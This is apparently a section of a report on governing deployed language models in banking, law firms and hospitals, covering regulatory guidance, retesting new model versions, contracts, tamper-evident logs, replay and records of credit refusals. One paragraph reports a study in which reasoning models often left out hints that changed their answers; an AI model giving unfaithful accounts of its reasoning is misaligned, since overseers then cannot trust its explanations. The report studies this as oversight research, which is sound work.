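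The replacement, SR 26-2, does not cover generative AI. The agencies excluded such models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC bulletin announcing the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is also looser for the models it does cover. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices.

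A single loan file can therefore fall under two regimes, because the guidance covers the decision trees that compute the applicant's score but not the language model that turns the score into a one-page assessment. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that excluded tools are still subject to the risk-management expectations that apply to banks in general. By June 2026, examiners were already asking about such tools, including about vendors, subcontractors, "kill switches" and plans for failures, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters in a report carried as CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

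On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of generative AI, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new official term for AI, whatever a system's capability. The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could do, not to the model's sophistication (OCC, 2026). Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that AI-assisted underwriting falls in the second highest of four example risk tiers, below real-time credit decisions.

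According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if model updates, prompts or third-party modifications can change its behaviour. The OCC's framework also suggests that a bank record what a system is and is not designed to do, both before deployment and after any material change, as Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes. The framework advises examiners and creates no new requirements, so a bank that never retested its loan assistant would not break a rule in it, but examiners might raise concerns.

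Britain's counterpart to SR 26-2, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, whereas SR 26-2 defines a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. A system that drafts credit assessments therefore fits the British definition more easily.

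### Validating a model that the vendor hides

The US guidance describes validation as checking whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Validation has three components: reviewing the model's design, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and ongoing monitoring. A bank that rents a closed model can do little to review its design because it can't see the training data or the weights.

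The guidance's principles still apply when a vendor withholds code, data or methods, and the bank or an outside party should still validate the product. For models that are hard to assess theoretically, the agencies accept practical substitutes such as comparison with other models. These provisions don't formally cover generative AI, but a bank can still apply them to its loan assistant.

The bank could run 300 old loan files through the assistant and compare its figures, the risks it mentions and its ratings with assessments that experienced officers have checked. It could run the same files through a second model and examine where the two disagree. It could also ask the vendor for its test results, although the vendor chose what to test. Comparing the assistant's assessments with actual defaults would provide better evidence, but the vendor will probably have replaced the model before the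 defaults occur.

However the bank validates a hidden model, the results are only as durable as its evidence that the vendor has not changed anything.

Under the guidance, a bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the need is pressing, the bank may start earlier, provided it gives more attention to the model's limitations, tells the relevant people about them, and sets suitable controls, such as restricted use or closer monitoring.

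### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, unlike the US guidance, sets binding duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The supplier must show before sale that such a system meets the Act's requirements, in a process called conformity assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change after the system goes on sale or into service is substantial if it alters the purpose for which the supplier assessed the system, or if it affects compliance with the requirements and the supplier did not foresee it in the original assessment.

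The exception for foreseen changes works much like the FDA's plan. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the supplier described and assessed them at the outset. *Update Opacity* suggests that organisations could voluntarily adopt this structure for other systems, with requirements set in advance, monitoring in use, and a trigger for renewed checks.

The duties may not apply to all three operators. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals but does not mention companies, so an assistant that only drafts assessments of business borrowers may fall outside it. A law firm's research tool is normally outside the list too, because the relevant entry concerns courts. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval,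 including many medical devices.

Operators should be careful about changing a system themselves, because they can take on the supplier's legal duties. This can happen when a bank buys a high-risk credit-scoring system and substantially modifies it, for instance by replacing the underlying model. An unannounced change is harder to classify. The bank's original assessment did not foresee it, but the bank can find out whether it affected compliance only by testing, and it will not test for a change it has not noticed.

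The Act may also discourage useful updates. A high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date is generally subject to the Act's duties only if its design later changes significantly. A supplier can therefore avoid the cost of compliance by leaving an old system's faults unfixed.

### What lawyers' regulators ask

In the United States, the rules for lawyers govern their work. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and the association's Formal Opinion 512 adds that this is a continuing task because AI tools change quickly. Neither requires a firm to keep a list of model versions or to retest a tool after an update.

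A lawyer who reads every cited case will catch an invented one whichever model produced it. But reading citations won't reveal the cases that a new version misses, so a firm that tests an update should concentrate on omissions. It could keep 50 research questions from finished matters, with the authorities its lawyers eventually relied on, and count how many of those authorities the new version finds.

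### How many test cases a new version needs

Suppose a provider releases a new model and the hospital runs 300 interaction questions through it, drawn at random from real use, and finds no serious errors. The true error rate might still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, we look for the rate *p* at which 300 clean answers in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%.

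If a system makes no serious errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on its serious error rate is roughly 3/*n*, so a bound of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 such cases. At a hospital that asks 300 questions a day, a rate of 1% would mean three serious errors a day, and a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about two a week.

If the test does turn up an error, the hospital needs more cases to reach the same bound.

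| Serious errors found | Cases needed for a bound of 1% | Cases needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

A rule that accepts only a perfect score will reject many good versions. A model that makes a serious error once in 1,000 questions would fail the 300-question test about 26% of the time. The hospital may then be tempted to adjust the prompt and try again, which undermines the test. A version with a true serious-error rate of 0.5% has about a 22% chance of passing. If the hospital tries five such versions, each on 300 new questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%. Reusing the same 300 questions is worse, because staff will adjust the prompt to fix the mistakes they saw. The hospital should decide the number of attempts beforehand and keep some questions that nobody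 working on the prompt has seen.

Reading the answers takes up most of the time. At five minutes each, 300 answers take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250, or more than six weeks of one pharmacist's work. Stored answers can reduce this. Suppose the hospital has 3,000 questions with answers from the approved version that pharmacists have checked and, where necessary, corrected. The pharmacists must first remove or update any question whose right answer has changed since January. If the assistant gives its verdicts in a fixed form, such as the severity of the interaction and the recommended action, a program can then compare the new verdicts with the checked ones. If 90% match, the pharmacists have to read only the other 300 answers. They must also check a separate sample of the explanations, because the program compares only the verdicts.

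### When the old version is about to disappear

The hospital can run these tests without a deadline only while the old version is available. Once the provider retires that version, the hospital can't keep using the system it approved or return to it after switching. In 2025, Anthropic's published policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. One pharmacist could read 3,000 answers in that time, with about two weeks left to correct the prompt, repeat failed tests and get approval. With only two weeks' notice, the hospital would need more than three pharmacists working full-time just to read the answers.

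If the hospital runs out of time, it can do what the US guidance allows banks with an urgent need to do. It could test the new version on 300 questions before the switch and, if there are no serious errors, start using it with a pharmacist checking every answer before the doctor acts on it. At 300 questions a day, nine more days would bring the total to 3,000. The checks would take about 25 hours of pharmacists' time a day, and the pharmacists would have to look up each pair of drugs themselves to catch missing warnings. A hospital that can't spare the staff should restrict the assistant to less dangerous drugs or switch it off until the tests are done.

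It is better for the hospital to prepare before any notice arrives, either by testing each successor when the provider releases it or by keeping a second approved model from another company ready. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the old version for as long as its hardware and software support it.

Some providers also redirect an old model's name to a new model, as Together AI did with Mistral-7B. For operators, this is worse than a service that stops working, because an error message would at least alert them to the change.

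### Contract terms about change

Most of these problems are easier to handle if the contract covers them in advance, but ordinary contracts often don't. Ballard Spahr's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Banks’ Use Of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that the OCC doubts whether conventional service-level agreements and security reviews adequately address the risks of outside AI systems. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that existing suppliers may also change the underlying model while the contract's protections stay the same.

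| Term | What the operator should ask for | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Advance notice of changes to the weights, their compression, the provider's own instructions, filters and default settings | The contract covers only "material" changes and lets the provider decide which ones are material |
| Retirement | An earliest retirement date for each version, a period in which old and new both run, and an error message afterwards | The provider can shorten the period or redirect the old name |
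| Incident disclosure | Prompt notice of faults that affected answers, with dates and the requests involved | The contract covers data breaches and outages but not wrong answers |
| Audit rights | Access to the change log, or an independent auditor who can check which weights are running | The provider supplies only a general security report |

Steptoe and National Law Review both recommend requiring notice of material changes and incidents, and National Law Review adds audit rights and help with investigations. For agents, Mayer Brown advises a formal change procedure for any expansion of access or autonomy. This is advice to buyers, and providers need not agree to it. A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a five-lawyer firm will usually have to accept the standard ones. Anthropic's 60-day policy covers part of the second row of the table, since it provides notice that a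 model will be retired but not that the provider has compressed it or changed its servers.

A provider cannot disclose a fault it doesn't know about, even under a generous contract. Anthropic took more than a month to find the causes of its 2025 faults, so a promise to notify customers within 24 hours of discovery would have made little difference for most of that time. Notification would still have been useful afterwards, because a hospital that learned which days and requests the fault had affected could have checked those patients' prescriptions.

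## Records that let a past answer be reconstructed

After a fault, a hospital can find the affected patients only if it recorded what the assistant told their doctors. It needs the same records when a patient sues.

Suppose a doctor asked the assistant on 10 March whether a patient on warfarin could take clarithromycin. In November the patient sues, claiming that the answer contained no warning, that the doctor prescribed the antibiotic, and that he had a serious bleed. The court will want to know what the answer contained, why the assistant had certain passages to work from and not others, and what the doctor did with the answer.

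### What the hospital should have recorded in March

| Question | What to record | What stays uncertain without it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assistant tell the doctor? | Her question, the model's original output, and the text on her screen | Whether the model left out the warning or a filter deleted it |
| Why did it have that material? | The search query, the passages the search returned, their versions and ranking, and any data from tools | Whether the right monograph was missing, out of date, or present and ignored |
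| Which system answered? | The manifest, the model's version, the settings and any random seed | Whether this was the approved system |
| What did the doctor do? | When the answer appeared, whether she opened the source, what she prescribed, and any reason she gave | Whether she relied on the answer or never saw it |

Ordinary software logs tend to omit what the doctor did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what, which a list of inputs and outputs won't reveal. It proposes recording each point at which a person had to check the system, and who was responsible for the final decision. It illustrates this with an invented hiring process and a real dispute over an Air Canada chatbot, so it doesn't show that the extra records would help investigators reach better conclusions. IAPP's *EU AI Act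 deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly warns that evidence of human oversight means a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, not an organisational chart.

Such records are easy to misread. If the doctor prescribed the antibiotic six seconds after the answer appeared, the patient's lawyer will argue that the doctor didn't think about it, but she may have checked the drug interaction elsewhere beforehand. A click on the source doesn't prove that she read it, either.

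Keeping records in order is harder than storing them. A hospital that asks 300 questions a day will fill less than 7 GB a year if each question and everything the model read for it take up 60 kB. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a paper on AI agents that develop trading strategies, gave a language model the records of 44 past runs and asked it to find particular pieces of evidence. When the files were arranged by stage and linked to each other, the model found all the evidence, and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. It found 43.2% when the same files were in no order and 27.6% when it had only the final files, and the researchers could not replay any decisions in either case.

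A lawyer with weeks to search a disordered archive would probably do better than the model, which could look up only a limited number of files. But even the lawyer couldn't find a retrieved passage if nobody had saved it.

### Making a log tamper-evident

A plain log establishes what the assistant said only if the court trusts the hospital not to have edited it. The hospital has a motive to add the missing warning, and an administrator with database access could do so in a minute.

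A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry gets a hash that covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where *e*ₙ is entry number *n* and H is the hash function. If someone changes the entry for 10 March, its hash changes, and every later hash in the log is then wrong.

An administrator who controls the whole log can get round this by recomputing all the hashes since March. By mid-November that means about 75,000 entries, which an ordinary computer can process in seconds. The hospital therefore sends the latest hash every night to an outside time-stamping service, which signs it together with the date. A rewritten chain would not match the signed hashes, and the hospital can't forge the signatures. Only an edit made on 10 March itself, before that night's hash was sent, would escape detection.

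The outside party never sees a patient's data, because it receives only a hash. If the hospital arranges each day's 300 entries in a Merkle tree and has the top hash signed, it can prove to the court that one entry belongs to the log by producing that entry and nine hashes, without revealing the other 299 entries.

These techniques are much older than language models. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on auditing groups of AI agents, traces them to systems such as PeerReview, in which computers sign all their messages and witnesses audit the logs. PeerReview guarantees that the owner of a correctly working machine can always disprove a false accusation. The hospital might benefit in the same way. If the assistant gave a warning that the doctor overlooked, a log that the hospital could not have edited would be much stronger evidence of this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*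 (2026) provides a working example in Python, but leaves for later research how auditors and regulators would use such records.

A tamper-evident log can still contain entries that were wrong when they were written. If the software recorded the model's output before a filter removed a warning, the log will show a warning that the doctor never saw. The software may also have failed to write an entry. The hospital can detect this by showing a record number with every answer and copying it into the patient's chart. If an entry is missing, the number in the chart will have no match in the log.

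### Running the question again

A replayable record contains enough to put the same question to the same system again: the full input, the retrieved passages, the settings, the manifest and archived copies of the components. The copies are needed because the manifest's hashes can identify a file but not recreate it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) says that anyone who reports a replay should state what they repeated and what they compared. A comparison of wording can find differences between two answers that give the same verdict on a drug.

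Exact replay is possible on machines the operator controls. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) achieved it for two types of medical device, within one class of hardware and one configuration of the serving software. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial tasks, got identical outputs at temperature zero from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but not from every model it tested. Its rating of these small models as suitable for all regulated tasks is doubtful advice for a hospital, because a model that misses the same drug interaction every time is easier to investigate but no safer.

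With a hosted model, an exact replay often fails because rounding varies with server traffic, and the provider may have changed the servers since the original answer. The provider may also have retired the model. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* notes that providers retire hosted versions on months' notice, whereas manufacturers must keep a device's technical documentation for at least 10 years, or 15 for an implant. The same type of graphics processor may not remain available that long either. Once the operator can no longer run the system, only the stored outputs are left, and they can't show how it would have answered a slightly different question.

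The hospital can check some steps without rerunning the model. It can repeat the search on an archived copy of March's document index to see whether the search returns the same passages. It can also run the saved output through March's filters to see whether they delete a warning. Similarly, the replays in *Reliable Before Profitable* reran the ordinary software but reused the model's saved proposal.

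The hospital can test the model itself by replaying the question many times and counting the results. Suppose the March version is still available, and 12 of 100 runs leave out the warning. The true rate is probably between 6% and 20%, so the answer in March looks like a recurring failure of this system. This matters in court because the hospital could have found a failure that common by repeating the question during its January test.

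If all 100 runs include the warning, the system probably omits it less than 3% of the time. The March answer could have been a rare accident, or the system could have been different in March. The replay can't distinguish these explanations, so the hospital also needs the saved results of its routine checks for changes. If one of those checks flagged a change in June, replays run in November are weak evidence about March.

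The hospital can also change one component at a time. Suppose the search in March missed the warfarin monograph, and 40 of 100 replays with March's passages leave out the warning. If adding the monograph cuts this to 2 of 100, the search was probably the main cause. The comparison is still useful with a newer model, but then it shows only that the missing passage matters to that model. It is better to run these tests early than to wait for a lawsuit. If the doctor reported the bleed in March, the hospital could have run them all within days, on the system that gave the answer.

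### Loan records on a blockchain

Sachan and colleagues built record-keeping into their small-business lending system. For each application, the software writes a file with the prompt, the response, the model's name, an explanation of the model's decision, and the underwriter's identity, final decision and computer address. It stores the full file in the cloud and an anonymised copy on the InterPlanetary File System, a network that keeps files on many computers and finds each one by its hash. It then records the hashes of both files on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers hold and extend only by agreement. The system records updates to the model's weights in the same way.

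To test the audit, the researchers randomly altered between 2% and 18% of the stored files, then recomputed the hashes and compared them with those on the blockchain. They timed this on a public blockchain, Polygon zkEVM, and a private one, Hyperledger Fabric. The audit took longer on both when more files were altered. Hyperledger Fabric handled 7.56% more transactions than Polygon zkEVM and had 6.15% less delay.

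The experiment measured speed, and its other results don't answer most of the hospital's questions. The researchers didn't try to reconstruct a past decision. Their description of the file doesn't mention the temperature or a random seed, which a replay would need. They altered files only after recording the hashes, so they didn't test what happens when someone enters false information to begin with. Their formula for tampering also requires both copies of a file to mismatch, so it would miss a change to only one. This may be a slip, but an operator should treat either mismatch as an alarm.

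They also didn't compare the blockchain with a simpler alternative, such as a log whose hashes an independent party signs every night. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a blockchain as a kind of trusted machine that many servers run together. Every server repeats every computation, so running a language model there would take far too much computation. In practice, people use the blockchain to store hashes or settle disputes about work done elsewhere.

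A large public blockchain network is much less likely than a single independent party to shut down, lose its records, or secretly sign a second version of the log for a client who paid enough. But the hospital can get most of this protection by sending its nightly hash to two or three unrelated organisations. A private blockchain adds nothing if the bank runs all its servers, since the bank could then rewrite it. It makes more sense for several banks that share a loan and don't trust one another or any outsider to keep the log.

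### What the law requires operators to keep

Three articles of the EU's AI Act cover logs for high-risk systems, and they will apply from the end of 2027 at the earliest. Article 12 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the supplier's monitoring after sale, or to the operator's own monitoring. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the times of each use and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't expressly require a credit-scoring system to log the full prompt or the retrieved passages. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of the model and the versions of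 the data, which would partly fill this gap.

Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, operators must keep the logs under their control for the same minimum. Under both articles, the period must suit the system's purpose, and data protection law can override it. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires. A hospital that treated six months as enough would have deleted the 10 March entry in September, two months before the patient sued. A hospital that rents a model may also have no right to the supplier's logs, in which case its duty to keep logs would not cover them.

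In the United States, Rule 17a-4 governs the records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or their customers. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's amendments (Federal Register, 2022), a firm that keeps electronic records can use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or it can keep an audit trail that lets it recreate an original record after a change or deletion. The trail must include the date and time of each creation, change and deletion (WilmerHale, *SEC adopts amendments to electronic recordkeeping requirements for broker dealers*, 2022).

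The rule governs how firms preserve records they already have to keep, and it doesn't make every chatbot answer such a record. FINRA, which oversees American broker-dealers, says in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The report adds that monitoring "may include" storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version the firm used and when. This is advice, so a firm that stored only its final documents would not break a rule by ignoring it.

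### Reasons for refusing credit

Under Regulation B, a US lender that refuses consumer or business credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or explain how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender refused the application because of its score, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the application passed scoring but a credit officer refused it, the reasons must come from the parts of the applicant's record that the officer reviewed.

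Suppose a credit officer refuses a loan to a bakery after reading the assistant's one-page assessment, which mentions falling profits. The bakery's file also shows a late tax payment, but the assessment leaves it out and she never opens the file. The bank can't cite the late payment as a reason for the refusal, even if it would have been a good one. To prove what she considered, the bank should save the assessment as she saw it and have her write down her reasons when she decides.

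Asking the model later why it rated the bakery as high risk is a poor substitute for a record, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the rating. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and assessing a loan file is a different task from answering exam questions, but a model that can leave out a hint that changed its answer could also leave out that the bakery's postcode affected its rating.

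The bank can learn more by changing the file and running the model again. If replacing the falling profits with steady ones moves the rating from high to medium risk in most of 100 runs, profits influenced the model. But this is evidence only about the model's assessment, and the legal question is what the officer considered.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders can't use their algorithm's complexity as an excuse for not giving a reason. It also warns that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty to give accurate reasons remains because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. The bureau has since amended the regulation, effective July 2026, but the three changes described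 in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, the discouraging of applicants and special credit programmes.

### Confidentiality and deletion

A log complete enough to reconstruct the March answer contains the patient's medicines, test results and diagnosis. Under the data minimisation principle in EU data protection law, an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs, and for no longer than it needs it. A law firm's log is also sensitive because of legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with her lawyer out of court but can be lost if they are disclosed to outsiders. If the firm sends an outside auditor its full prompts, with the client's facts and the lawyer's doubts about the case, the opposing side may argue that the prompts are no longer privileged.

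One remedy is to store hashes instead of text. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that keeps a hash of every prompt and response and saves the full text only if the user asks. Someone can use a hash to confirm a copy of the text later, but nobody can recover the text from it. If the hospital had kept only hashes, it could not tell the court what the assistant said. If the doctor had pasted the answer into the patient's chart, the hospital could check her copy against the hash, but the two would match only if she had not changed a single character.

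A hash can also reveal the data behind it when there are few enough possibilities to try them all. Sachan and colleagues put separate hashes of the underwriter's identity and her computer's internet address on the blockchain. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses in the common format, so anyone with a good graphics card could hash them all in seconds and look for a match. Someone could guess a short question about two common drugs in the same way. The usual defence is to add a long random number to each item before hashing it and keep that number secret, which Sachan and colleagues don't mention doing. They do keep customers' documents off the blockchain, as does *DeFi TrustBoost* (2025), a related lending framework, because data protection law restricts storage that nobody can erase.

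Removing personal details from the log is only a partial solution. The hospital can delete the patient's name without affecting a replay, but not necessarily his age or kidney function, which may have shaped the answer.

Keeping records only briefly reduces what can leak, but patients often have years to sue. In the United States, an organisation generally has to stop deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, but by then the records may already be gone. The hospital could instead keep the question and answer in the patient's chart, where rules on access and retention already apply. It could keep the search results and settings in a restricted log for as long as the patient can sue.

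If each link in the hash chain covers the hash of an entry rather than its text, the hospital can later delete the text and the secret random number without breaking the chain. A court could then confirm that an entry existed on 10 March, but not what it contained.
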